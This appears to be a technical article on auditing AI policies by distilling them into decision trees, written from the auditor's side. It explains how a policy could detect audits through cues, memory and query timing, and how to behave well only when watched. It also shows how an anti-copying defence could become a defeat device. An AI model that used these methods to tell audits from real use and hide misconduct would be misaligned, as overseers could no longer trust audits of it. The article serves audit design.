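# Could an AI policy behave differently on the states auditors sample for distillation?

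## What is an audit by distillation, and where do its states come from?

An audit by distillation examines an automated decision-maker that is too complicated to read. The auditor records what the system does in many situations, trains a much simpler model to do the same, and studies the simple model instead. The technique comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Researchers later applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The simple model is usually a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

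Distillation can make a policy much easier to read. In *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) distilled a neural network with 134,656 parameters that had learned to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The distilled policy is a single comparison with five parameters, and it also passes the threshold for solving the task.

A robot carries goods between shelves and packing tables in a warehouse where people also work. Its *state* is the situation it responds to at a given moment, which consists of its position, speed, load and distance to the nearest person. Its *action* is what it does next, limited here to driving fast, driving slowly or stopping. Its *policy* is the rule, here a trained network, that turns each state into an action. The site's safety rule requires the robot to drive slowly within three metres of a person.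 Slowing down reduces deliveries per hour, which is what the owner sells, so a policy that breaks the safety rule earns the owner more. *Misconduct* means any action the audit is meant to find, which in this example is driving fast within three metres of a person.

The same vocabulary applies to language models. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text generated so far as the state, which each new piece of text extends.

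### The audit step by step

The auditor first collects the *audited states*, say 100,000 sets of sensor readings. The auditor then queries the policy on each state, which means feeding it the readings and recording the action it outputs.

The auditor then trains a model to repeat the actions the policy took in the recorded states. This is called *behaviour cloning*, and it is ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the recorded action as the correct answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, define its objective as the number of recorded states in which the tree's action differs from the network's, which training aims to minimise. The resulting model is the *distilled copy*. For the robot, it might first check whether a person is within three metres. If so, its output is "drive slowly"; if not, it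 goes on to check load and speed.

The auditor then measures how good the copy is. *Fidelity* is the share of test states in which the copy and the policy choose the same action. In symbols, for n test states s,

fidelity = (1/n) · Σ 1[copy(s) = policy(s)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they do not. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, use this formula on 20,000 states that they kept out of the training set.

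An auditor can read a small tree directly. A larger one calls for formal verification, in which a program either finds a state where the tree breaks a stated rule or proves that none exists. This is feasible because a tree divides the space of states into finitely many regions, with one action or one simple formula in each. If the copy obeys the rule, the auditor then concludes that the original does too.

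### Three sources of states

The simplest way for the auditor to collect states is to log the policy's own runs as the robot works. These states are realistic, but a competent policy visits few kinds of them. It avoids bad positions, so its logs contain few examples of how to get out of one. Engelhardt, Meinen and colleagues (2024), in *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test*, had this problem with a physical cart on a 1.5-metre track that must swing a hanging aluminium rod upright and balance it. In a typical episode of 1,000 time steps, their network had the rod up by step 151 and then held it there, so a full log would have shown mostly a rod standing still. They kept only the first 350 steps of 92 episodes, 32,200 states in all, but trees trained on those states still rarely got the rod upright.

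Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that if a copy errs with probability ε in the states the original visits, its expected number of mistakes over a run of T steps in control can reach T²ε. The first mistake leads into states that the training record never covered, and more mistakes follow there. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, a mistake at every step. Although an auditor doesn't plan to let the copy control a real robot, a formal proof about whole runs describes what happens when the copy controls the robot, so a copy that drifts off course is poorly suited to such a proof.

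Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), takes states from the copy's runs. In the first round, the auditor runs the original policy and trains a copy on the recorded states and actions. In each later round, the auditor runs the latest copy, queries the original policy for its action in every state the copy reaches, adds the answers to the record, and trains a new copy on everything so far. The auditor then keeps the copy that does best in validation. Early copies perform badly and reach states that become irrelevant as the copies improve, so Ross and colleagues let the original policy take some of the steps, with a share that shrinks over the rounds. With the extra queries, the guaranteed bound on the performance gap grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error on the copies' own runs and u is the most performance that a single wrong action can lose if the original takes over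 afterwards. If the original can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small.

On the physical pendulum, the same kind of loop added 1,750 states per round. By round seven, the best tree averaged a return of 7,595, compared with 7,139 for the network.

Recent theory has revised the explanation for this advantage. Zhang and colleagues found that behaviour cloning on a fixed record already matches the expert when the student is rich enough to represent it, and proved that it hits a hard limit when the student is not. They worked with language models, but a small tree that imitates a large network presumably faces the same limit. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies experts that sometimes err at random. A learner trying to match the error-free version of such an expert from a fixed record may need a number of runs that grows exponentially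 with their length. Polynomial growth is enough if the learner can query the expert along its own runs. Matching the error-free version suits training better than auditing, since an auditor wants the student to copy the expert's errors too.

Finally, the auditor can invent states, either by altering a recorded one, such as by moving the person one metre closer, or by drawing them at random without running the policy. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) describes trees fitted to 10,000 states drawn uniformly from a space with two coordinates. The trees matched the policy in over 99% of sampled states, so the study does not count them as approximations. That seems fair for two coordinates but not for a robot with dozens of sensor readings, because 10,000 random points would leave nearly all of that space unsampled.

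Engelhardt and colleagues tried random states in their 2023 comparison. They recorded the range of each sensor reading during the network's runs, widened it by one and a half times the interquartile range on each side, and drew points uniformly from the resulting box. Some of these points are physically impossible. For example, their pendulum's state includes both the sine and the cosine of its angle, and most random pairs of numbers are not the sine and cosine of any angle. They avoided this problem by drawing the angle itself, but warn that less obvious constraints can be missed. Random sampling also collects the network's answers in states where they don't matter. The hill-climbing network gave odd commands in regions it never entered, and trees trained on points from the box learned those commands.

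Across the paper's seven control tasks, the depths of the shallowest trees that solved each task summed to 18 for states from the tree's own runs, at least 35 for random points and at least 37 for states from the network's runs. The tree's own runs clearly gave the best result, but this matters less to an auditor than how closely the tree matches the network, because the score measures how well the tree does the task. Several trees did the task better than the networks they came from, so they must act differently from those networks in some states.

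Li and colleagues make the related complaint that DAgger-style collection adds some states the original might never meet, and that these states affect the structure of the tree. They measured the effect on the video game Pong, using a statistical distance between the states the original visits and the states the copy visits. The distance was 0.34 for trees built with added states. Trees from their own method, which uses only the original's runs, played about as well and had a distance of 0.09. Dropping the added states without changing the method produced trees about as faithful to the original as those from the new method, but they scored only −7.6 in the game, where a perfect score is 21.

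### VIPER's loop and its proofs

The best-known algorithm of this kind is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It takes as input a trained network, a number of rounds (N) and a number of runs per round (M).

1. Start with an empty record and put the network in control.
2. Let whatever is in control complete M runs. For every state on the way, write down the action that the network would choose.
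3. Add these pairs to the record from all earlier rounds.
4. Redraw a training set from the record, with more weight on states where a wrong action is costly.
5. Fit a decision tree to that set and put the tree in control for the next round.
6. After N rounds, return the tree that did best in cross-validation.

From the second round on, every new state comes from a tree's run, and the network only gives the action it would take there. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten runs, so the network played ten of the 800 runs. An auditor who uses VIPER as published learns mainly what a network would do in states that a tree reached.

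The trees did make proofs possible, including one for a toy version of Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. The network and a tree with 31 nodes both played perfectly. The tree never loses if a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps. Bastani and colleagues checked this claim with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints has a solution, and found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. They fixed this in one version by adding a node to the top of the tree and in another by making the paddle slightly longer. With either fix, Z3 proved the claim in under five seconds, assuming that the ball's vertical speed never falls below a set minimum.

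The results for cart-pole, in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, were narrower. Z3 proved that a tree with three nodes keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the network nor its tree had a second property, stability, which means that the system settles back to its target after a small disturbance. Bastani and colleagues proved stability in a small region around the target by distilling a different controller, one from classical control theory.

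The counterexample in toy Pong exposed a flaw in the tree that the original network did not have, and Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network had other flaws. This hardly mattered for their purpose, since they meant the tree to replace the network, but it matters in an audit because the network stays in use.

### Current practice

Researchers still distill networks into trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) does this, then prunes the trees step by step and records how much each step reduces the reward.

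Farooq and Iqbal went further towards something like a certification. They trained teams of simulated drones to capture three targets on a 20-by-20 grid while exchanging messages. They took 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and fitted one tree per drone. The trees reached a fidelity of only 78.2% on the raw sensor readings, but 97.9% with 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. They then translated the trees into the language of PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in a random process, and checked 18 properties. Sixteen held, including all five about safety, and the computed probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

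Others distil a policy to explain it to people. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used DAgger to turn an agent's policy into a tree, picked out the branch that leads to the agent's current action, and had a language model describe that branch in plain English. In a study with 29 participants, the explanations raised the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move about fourfold. But participants could not reliably tell when an explanation contained false statements, and some were content with explanations that did not fit the agent's actual strategy. Zhang and colleagues concede that such explanations are not guaranteed to match the real decision process.

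Two careful auditors could also fit trees to the same record and get different rules. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) reported in *CDT* that explaining a policy through an imitating tree is inherently unstable, and the two pendulum studies trained ten trees at a time because trees fitted to identical data differed so much.

### What a proof about the copy proves

Suppose a solver proves that the distilled copy of the robot's network never drives fast within three metres of a person. The proof covers every state, sampled or not, but it applies to the network only in states where the network and the copy choose the same action. Fidelity estimates how often they do so in the audited states. On its own, it gives no information about how often they agree in *states in use*, the states the robot meets when it does its real work.

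Suppose the auditor collects all the states in a test hall, where volunteers in yellow vests walk among the shelves. The network slows down for yellow vests but not for the grey clothes that staff wear in the warehouse. The copy learns "slow down near people", matches the network in 99% of held-out states from the hall, and passes formal verification. Every step of this audit is correct except the final inference that the network will also slow down near people in the warehouse, and more data from the hall would only make the auditor more confident in that inference.

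Claims about whole runs are even harder to transfer from the copy to the original, because one different action puts the robot somewhere the copy would not have been. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound. If the copy disagrees with the original on a share ε of decisions and a run lasts H steps, then the original's probability of a bad event is at most the copy's probability plus H·ε. With their figures of ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the added term is 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative, as they acknowledge. For the bound to show that the collision risk is under their 1% limit, the copy would have to disagree with the original on fewer than one in about 29,000 decisions, and their whole validation set contains fewer decisions than that.

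Farooq and Iqbal resorted to simulation and ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes. Networks and trees differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on the three safety properties compared, and by 4.4 points on the chance of capturing all three targets in time. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding, which helps explain why the safety figures are so similar. This is decent evidence, and better than fidelity alone, because it concerns the networks themselves. But the episodes came from the same simulator with the same random starting positions, so networks that flew safely there and recklessly elsewhere would have passed both checks. Farooq and Iqbal say that their guarantees do not extend to clustered or adversarial starts.

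### Three culprits

A policy might behave differently on audited states because of an accident of training, which would harm the audit even if nobody intended it. When a policy looks better in audited states than in use, and someone or something gains from that, there are three quite different culprits to consider.

If the auditor's queries pass through the owner's computers, the owner can rig the answers by having a well-behaved policy reply while a different policy drives the robots. The policy driving the robots then doesn't need to be able to tell when it is being audited. Sampling better states doesn't help much as long as the owner can tell which inputs are the auditor's queries, so the auditor has to establish which system is replying.

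A designer can build a policy that behaves differently under audit. In this case the auditor queries the same network that drives the robots, but the network contains a *test detector*, meaning whatever part of a system distinguishes audited states from states in use. The detector might respond to the test hall's floor markings, or to sensor readings that no real run would produce. The policy is still one fixed rule that maps states to actions, so a query in the right state would expose the difference. The design may also leave traces in code, training data or correspondence.

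Training can also produce a switching policy that nobody asked for. Suppose that during development the robot gained reward for fast deliveries everywhere but lost reward for speeding only in an aisle with safety monitors. The network can learn to slow down where monitors are visible and speed up elsewhere. Its test detector would then be spread across its parameters, and no line of code would reveal it. The owner may not know about it, so questioning the owner could not rule it out.

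## How could a policy tell audited states apart, and how much could it hide?

A test detector can only use information that reaches the policy. For the warehouse robot, that means the current sensor readings, anything the policy has stored from earlier ones, and perhaps a clock. A difference between audited states and states in use is a cue only if it shows up in this information. The way an auditor collects states determines which cues exist, and a simple result from probability theory limits how much misconduct a policy can use them to hide.

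### Cues in the states

Invented states are the easiest to recognise because some are physically impossible, such as a fully loaded robot moving at a speed only an empty one can reach. A detector needs only a rough model of which readings occur together to catch these.

Sampled readings can also fall outside the range that occurs in use. Suppose an auditor samples from a widened box like the one Engelhardt and colleagues used in 2023. For a reading spread evenly over its range, the box is 2.5 times as wide as the range, so 60% of draws fall outside the range. With four such readings, over 97% of the sampled states contain at least one value that never occurred in the recorded runs.

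Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024), in *Stealthy Imitation*, studied the same problem from the viewpoint of an attacker who wants to copy a control policy by querying it. The attacker has no access to the machine the policy controls and doesn't know which sensor readings are valid. The attacker first draws each reading from a bell curve centred on zero and trains a copy on the policy's answers, then shifts the bell curves towards states where the copy is easy to tell from the original, and repeats the process.

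The shift relies on a hunch that a policy behaves in complicated ways where it had plenty of training and in simple ways elsewhere. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with 600 sampling distributions on each of three simulated robots. The further a distribution lay from the real states, the smaller the copy's error, with rank correlations between −0.78 and −0.84. High fidelity is therefore no evidence that an auditor sampled realistic states, and it may even be a sign that the auditor sampled regions where the policy behaves simply.

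A copy's good performance also doesn't show that the states used to train it were realistic. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the stolen copy earned about 97% of the original's return after five million queries. But the attacker drew every reading independently, while the robot's real readings are clearly correlated, so a detector could have recognised many of the queries.

States from the copy's runs, as in DAgger and VIPER, contain a different cue, because the copy's mistakes lead to situations the original would have avoided. A robot whose policy keeps to the middle of the aisle almost never ends up wedged against a shelf, so a detector can treat a wedged robot as a sign of an audit. The owner gives up almost nothing by having the policy behave well in such states, because they hardly ever occur in use.

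A policy with memory has a stronger cue. Suppose it outputs "stop" but the next state shows the robot still moving, because the copy was in control and kept driving. In normal use, the robot carries out the policy's actions, so a series of ignored commands points clearly to an audit.

States logged from the policy's own runs are the closest match to the states in use, but how close depends on where those runs took place. A simulator may produce noiseless distance readings, people who walk at constant speed, or time steps of exactly a tenth of a second. A test hall has real sensors and real people, but it also has its own cues, such as the yellow vests. Even a log from the warehouse goes out of date when the owner moves the shelves, and a policy with its own clock can distinguish a replayed state from a current one.

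### Cues in how the states arrive

An auditor who shuffles recorded states and submits them one at a time removes them from their original order. In the toy version of Pong that Bastani and colleagues used, the ball loses no speed to friction or bounces, so its horizontal and vertical speeds stay constant throughout a run. Each shuffled state looks normal on its own, but a policy that remembered the previous state could infer from any change in those speeds that the two states came from different runs.

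For a language model, the state includes the session's history. A real session may contain forty messages, some failed commands and a half-finished file, while an invented one often opens with a tidy request. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists several such differences between evaluation and deployment, including prompt structure, whether earlier interactions carry over, which tools the model can use, and formatting quirks.

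The rate and timing of queries can also reveal an audit. A robot in use might request ten decisions per second during working hours, while an auditor might submit 100,000 states in one evening from a single account. This information usually reaches the owner's server and not the policy, so it mainly helps an owner who wants to rig the answers. The policy can also use it if the server passes it on, for instance as a timestamp in a language model's prompt.

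Owners of commercial models have experience detecting such signals because they try to stop competitors from copying their models. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, mention rate limits, usage quotas, behavioural fingerprinting and monitoring for coordinated activity across accounts. They also cite OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek sent queries through disguised third-party routers to escape detection. An auditor who wanted queries to pass as ordinary traffic would face the same monitoring.

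### The limit on switching

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. It ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose someone sees one state that is equally likely to come from the audit or from use, and has to guess which. If the distance between the audit and use distributions is d, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + d)/2. With d = 0.05 that is 52.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

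Let P be the distribution of what the policy observes in use, and Q the distribution of what it observes under audit. The policy is a fixed rule, so there is a definite set M of observations in which it commits misconduct. Its rate of misconduct is P(M) in use and Q(M) under audit. Since M is a single event, the definition of the distance gives

|P(M) − Q(M)| ≤ d(P, Q).

The bound also holds for a policy that acts partly at random, because such a policy is equivalent to choosing a fixed rule at random, and the bound holds for each rule. If P and Q are identical, the two rates are equal and no policy, however capable, can switch. The auditor doesn't need to know how the detector works or which kind of misconduct to look for.

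The argument holds only if "what the policy observes" includes everything that reaches the policy, including memory and clock readings, and if whether an action counts as misconduct depends only on what the policy observes and does. The second condition fails if, for example, people in the warehouse often stand behind shelves where no sensor detects them. The robot may then break the three-metre rule more often in the warehouse than in the test hall, even though its policy hasn't switched.

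Santos-Grueiro proves a related bound using mutual information, which measures how much the observed history reveals about whether the setting is evaluation or deployment. The gap in average harm between the two settings is at most B·√(2I), where B is the greatest harm a single action can do and I is the mutual information. When the settings are equally likely, the total variation bound is at least as tight as this one. Neither bound is easy to compute for long histories, and Santos-Grueiro concedes that the mutual information is generally intractable.

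### A worked example

A policy gains nothing from misconduct in most states, so in practice it can usually hide far less than the bound allows. Suppose the policy gains from speeding in 5% of states, both in use and under audit. It has a detector that recognises 60% of states in use and mistakes 1% of audited states for states in use. The policy speeds whenever it would gain from speeding and the detector classifies the state as in use. A detector this good can exist only if the total variation distance is at least 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59.

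If the detector's output is unrelated to whether speeding is advantageous, the policy speeds in 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of states in use. Under audit it speeds in 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% of states, or one in 2,000. An auditor who draws 2,000 states independently has a (1 − 0.0005)^2000 ≈ 37% chance of seeing no speeding. If the audited states had the same distribution as the states in use, the policy would speed in 3% of them too, and the chance of seeing no speeding would be 0.97^2000, less than one in 10^26.

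The table adds two cases with a much smaller distance.

| Audited states | Misconduct in use | Misconduct under audit | Chance that 2,000 audited states show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in use | 3% | 3% | Below one in 10^26 |
| Distance 0.59; detector recognises 60% of states in use and mistakes 1% of audited ones | 3% | 0.05% | 37% |
| Distance 0.05; detector recognises 6% and mistakes 1% | 0.3% | 0.05% | 37% |
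| Distance 0.05; the audit leaves out exactly the states where misconduct pays | 5% | 0% | 100% |

In the third row, making the audited states more realistic cuts the hidden misconduct to a tenth. In the last row, the distance is also 0.05, but the policy can hide all its misconduct. This happens if the 5% of states where the policy gains from speeding are the ones with a person nearby, and the auditor's log happens to contain none of them. The policy doesn't need a detector in this case. A small distance is therefore reassuring only if it is small compared with the rate of misconduct that the auditor cares about.

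If the true rate were 0.15%, 2,000 independent states would all come out clean only about 5% of the time, so a clean sample lets the auditor claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 0.15%. That claim applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled. It is correct for that distribution in the example, since the rate under audit is 0.05%, but the rate in use is twenty times the limit. For states in use, the auditor can claim only that the rate is below 0.15% plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is 0.59, so the limit is about 59%, which is nearly worthless.

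### Would more states help?

Auditing more states helps as long as the detector sometimes makes mistakes. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows that if misconduct appears in a share ε of audited states, ln(1/η)/ε independent queries are enough to see it at least once with probability 1 − η. A 95% chance requires about 100 queries at a rate of 3%, but about 6,000 at a rate of 0.05%. The detector in the example therefore multiplies the number of queries needed by sixty. Making 6,000 simple queries to a small network is still feasible. But the auditor doesn't know the detector's error rate, so no number of clean results shows that the sample was large enough.

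If a policy gets better at detecting audits, the number of samples needed to measure its misconduct can become impractical. Srivastava considers an evaluator who must estimate the rate of harm in use from evaluation samples, without knowing whether the model is safe or unsafe. Suppose an unsafe policy misbehaves in every state in use but in only one audited state in 10,000. By Srivastava's theorem, no method of estimation based on 2,000 audited states can keep its expected error below about 20 percentage points for both the safe and the unsafe model. Most samples of that size from the unsafe policy contain no misconduct, so they look exactly like samples from the safe one.

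A policy can behave differently on audited states without having a hidden aim. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that engineers tested on data with very little snow. A customer in a snowy region encounters snow on nearly every trip, so a fault that appears only in snow occurs far more often for that customer than in the tests.

An auditor with samples from both settings can try to measure the distance by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier is right 80% of the time on new, evenly mixed samples, the distance is at least about 0.6. But if it does no better than chance, the distance could still be large, because the policy may use a cue that the classifier missed.

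Srivastava gives an extreme case based on cryptography. Whoever runs the real environment attaches to every state a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. The policy checks the code and misbehaves if it is valid. The policy can therefore tell real use from an audit almost perfectly, but an auditor without the key can't find a single triggering state in any feasible amount of time. The proof assumes, however, that the auditor has no states from real use and can't run the code check. Replaying states logged in the warehouse would also replay their valid codes, which is a strong argument for collecting states from real use. A designer could counter this by including the time in the code and having the policy reject old codes.

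### How memory adds up weak cues

The policy considered so far has no memory and judges each state separately, so it gains nothing from a longer audit. A policy with memory can combine cues across queries, even when each cue is almost useless alone.

Suppose the distance is d for each state and the states are independent. One can then draw a state from the audit and a state from use together in such a way that the two are identical with probability 1 − d. Srivastava repeats this trick for n states. All n pairs are identical with probability (1 − d)^n, and in that case the policy observes the same thing in both settings. The distance between the two sequences is therefore at most

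1 − (1 − d)^n.

With d = 0.05 and n = 50, this is about 0.92, so a policy that could hardly tell the settings apart at first may be able to do so almost every time after 50 states.

Whether the distance can reach 0.92 depends on the type of cue. It does if 5% of states in use have a feature that never appears under audit, such as a forklift in view. A policy with memory can wait for a forklift, which takes 20 states on average, and then misbehave for the rest of the session. If speeding is useful in 5% of states, independently of forklifts, a policy without memory could speed only when a forklift was in view, which would be in 0.25% of states in use. With memory, its rate of speeding approaches 5% in long sessions, and it never speeds under audit.

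Evidence accumulates more slowly from cues that appear in both settings with slightly different frequencies. Suppose the robot's left sensor gives the higher reading in 52.5% of states in use and in 47.5% of audited states. The distance per state is again 0.05, but after 50 states it is only about 0.27. Reaching 0.92 takes roughly 1,250 states, which is still only about two minutes of driving at ten states per second.

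Real states are not independent, which can make an audit either harder or easier for a policy to detect. Consecutive readings from a robot mostly repeat each other, so 50 of them carry less information than 50 independent draws. But the order of states can help a policy recognize an audit even when each state is realistic, as with the shuffled Pong states. For a policy with memory, the auditor should therefore apply the bound to the whole history the policy has observed, because a small distance per state does not guarantee a small distance per session.

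The auditor could erase the policy's memory before each query so that the policy can't build up evidence that it is being audited. But if robots in use run all day, an empty memory is itself a sign of an audit. The designer of a switching policy could easily exploit this by having it behave well for the first hour after every restart.

Replaying complete sessions avoids the problem but can leave the auditor with far fewer independent observations. If the policy decides once per session whether to misbehave, 2,000 states from 40 sessions of 50 states count as only 40 observations. If all 40 sessions are clean, the auditor can put an upper limit of about 7% on the share of sessions with misconduct, compared with the 0.15% they might have expected from 2,000 states. That limit applies only to sessions like the ones in the audit.

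### A benign precedent in defences against copying

Developers already build policies that answer suspicious queries differently, to stop others from cheaply stealing a model by training their own on its answers. Auditing by distillation involves the same technical process.

Zhuang and colleagues propose a defence against their own attack. The owner knows the valid range of each sensor, which the researchers define as running from the lowest to the highest value that occurred during training. When a query falls outside this range, the policy replies with a random action. The researchers advise against refusing to answer, because the attacker could learn from a refusal where the valid range ends.

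Against an attacker with a budget of 50 million queries, the defence cut the copies' returns on three simulated robots from 98%, 101% and 47% of the original's to 0%, 7% and 4%. It also stopped the attacker's estimate of the state distribution from improving. The estimate's divergence from the real distribution shrank by 75% to 83% without the defence and grew by 6% to 9% with it.

According to Zhuang and colleagues, the defence does not reduce performance for the owner, since valid queries still get correct answers. This holds as long as real states stay within the range that occurred in training. A faulty sensor or an unusually heavy load could push a reading outside that range, and a warehouse robot would then act at random near people. A real product would need a safer response to such readings.

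The safer response poses the greater risk to audits. Random actions are hard to imitate, so an auditor who ran into this defence would notice that the copy's fidelity was poor. But if the policy replies to out-of-range queries with "drive slowly", a copy can learn that perfectly. The auditor then gets high fidelity and a tree that shows no bad behaviour, and the owner has an innocent explanation for the code. Changing one line turns a defence against theft into a *defeat device*, a mechanism that makes a product behave differently under test than in normal use.

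### Defences that alter every answer

For language models, the best-studied defence works without a detector. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how a model picks each token, the small unit of text that it writes one at a time. Normally it picks a token with a probability that depends on p, the probability the model assigns to that token. Under their method, the chance of picking a token is proportional to

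p^(1/τ) · e^(λΔ),

where τ is the usual setting for randomness, Δ estimates how much a student model would suffer from training on that token, and λ sets the strength of the effect. The resulting text should still be useful to a reader but harmful as training data.

The owner doesn't know which student a thief will train, so Savani and colleagues estimate Δ using a small model as a stand-in. They copy this model and nudge the copy's parameters in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task. If the copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would push a student in the wrong direction. This takes only two extra runs of the small model per token.

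The tests used mathematics problems and a student from a different model family than the stand-in. The teacher could still answer 70% of problems correctly while training on its answers left the student worse than before. Simply making the teacher's answers more random did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats this method and a related one, Defensive Output Generation, as versions of the same problem, in which the owner looks for the changes to the teacher's answers that harm the student most. The methods differ mainly in which changes they allow and which students they target. The paper focuses on defences that a copier can't easily detect. An auditor would also want to detect them, because a copy trained on such answers may imitate the teacher poorly for reasons unrelated to misconduct.

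Antidistillation sampling alters the answers for every user, so the auditor sees the same behaviour as everyone else, and the method doesn't affect the total variation bound. But Libon and colleagues point out that users then need more attempts to get a correct answer. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, think that even a 10% relative loss in the teacher's performance would probably be too much for a commercial product. An owner can avoid most of that loss by altering answers only when a query looks like part of a copying attempt. This requires a detector, which an auditor's queries are likely to set off.

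Some providers already try to hinder copying by altering what users receive. Libon and colleagues describe two such measures, which were revealed when the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. One silently adds fabricated tool definitions to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model gets before the user's text. The other replaces the model's reasoning between tool calls with a summary. OpenAI also shows summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original.

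### Why thieves can work around these defences and auditors can't

Antidistillation sampling looks like weak protection against theft. Libon and colleagues found that the altered answers often contain repetitive passages, and that deleting these before training undoes much of the damage. They also let the copier ask again whenever an answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as problems, the student almost fully recovered at the three mildest settings tested. Forcing every answer to begin with "First", where the interface allowed it, added about five percentage points to the student's accuracy.

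Javaheri and colleagues trained students on the teacher's altered answers, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. They tried three strengths of the defence, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After the extra training, students of the two milder versions did almost as well as a student of the unaltered teacher. Only the strongest version caused lasting damage, which they attribute to how bad the teacher had become.

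These repairs work for a thief, who wants a capable copy, but not for an auditor, who wants an accurate one with all the original's faults. A defence that hardly slows down a thief can therefore still ruin an audit. Deleting passages, discarding wrong answers and rewarding the copy for correct ones all make it better at the task but less like the policy under audit. For example, if the auditor kept asking until the robot's policy gave a safe answer, the record would contain no misconduct, however often the policy misbehaved.

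The owner could switch off all such defences for the auditor, but only by identifying the auditor's queries, and an owner who can identify them can also rig the answers. If the auditor accepts the exemption, it therefore needs separate proof of which policy is answering. Otherwise, its queries have to pass as ordinary use under the owner's copying detector, which is about as hard as getting past a detector built to defeat audits.

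## Can the distilled copy miss misconduct even when the states are representative?

Suppose the audited states have the same distribution as the states in use, so the total variation distance between them is zero and the record contains misconduct at its true rate. The distilled copy can still omit the misconduct, because a small tree can't reproduce everything in a large record and tends to lose whatever is rare.

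This is *approximation error*: the record of audited states contains the misconduct, but the copy doesn't reproduce it. Evasion keeps misconduct out of the record, so no analysis of the record can find it. If the auditor can state the misconduct as a rule, such as "no driving fast within three metres of a person", the obvious precaution is to search the record for violations before training any tree. With misconduct in 1% of 100,000 audited states, the search would find about 1,000 cases. The copy is more useful when the auditor doesn't know in advance what the misconduct looks like, or wants a proof that also covers unsampled states.

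### How a tree loses rare behaviour

Each leaf of a decision tree outputs one action, the most common one among the training states that reach it. If the policy drove slowly in 95 of those states and fast in five, the leaf outputs "drive slowly". Another split could separate the five states from the rest, but only if some sensor reading distinguishes them and the tree's size limit allows it.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a network that relieves overloaded lines in a simulated power grid by switching connections. The network used 149 different actions in the stressed states they recorded. The decision tree they distilled from it had 100 leaves with one action each, so it must lack at least 49 of those actions. A single leaf covered 89.6% of the samples. The tree chose the network's most probable action in 78.3%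 of test states.

The network picks its actions at random with learned probabilities, and the researchers recorded three draws per state, so some of the 149 actions were improbable choices. A tree that always gives the same answer in the same state can't represent such choices. Suppose the warehouse robot's network drove fast near people with 5% probability. A tree could match the network's most probable action in every state, and so score 100% fidelity, yet never drive fast near anyone. When a policy acts partly at random, the auditor should therefore compare the probabilities of actions as well as the most probable action.

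The tree also ran the grid better than the network, lasting the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes compared with the network's 37. Dmitruka and Freivalds think one reason is that the network sometimes samples a poor action and the tree doesn't. An auditor who tested only the tree would therefore overrate the network. Reading the tree could also mislead the auditor, because the tree's choices depended mainly on how the grid was connected, and the network's on how heavily the lines were loaded.

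Deleting parameters to compress a network can have a similar effect. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that networks of very different sizes scored about the same overall but behaved quite differently on a narrow subset of images. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) studied medical images, where rare cases can be clinically important, and also recommends looking beyond aggregate performance.

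### What a fidelity figure leaves open

Suppose the policy commits misconduct in 100 of 10,000 test states, or 1%. A copy with 98.5% fidelity disagrees with the policy in 150 of those states. The 150 can include all 100 cases of misconduct, so the copy may never misbehave. It would then pass every formal check for misconduct, and most readers would consider its fidelity excellent.

In states where the two choose the same action, any misconduct by the policy is also misconduct by the copy. It follows that

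policy's misconduct rate ≤ copy's misconduct rate + (1 − fidelity).

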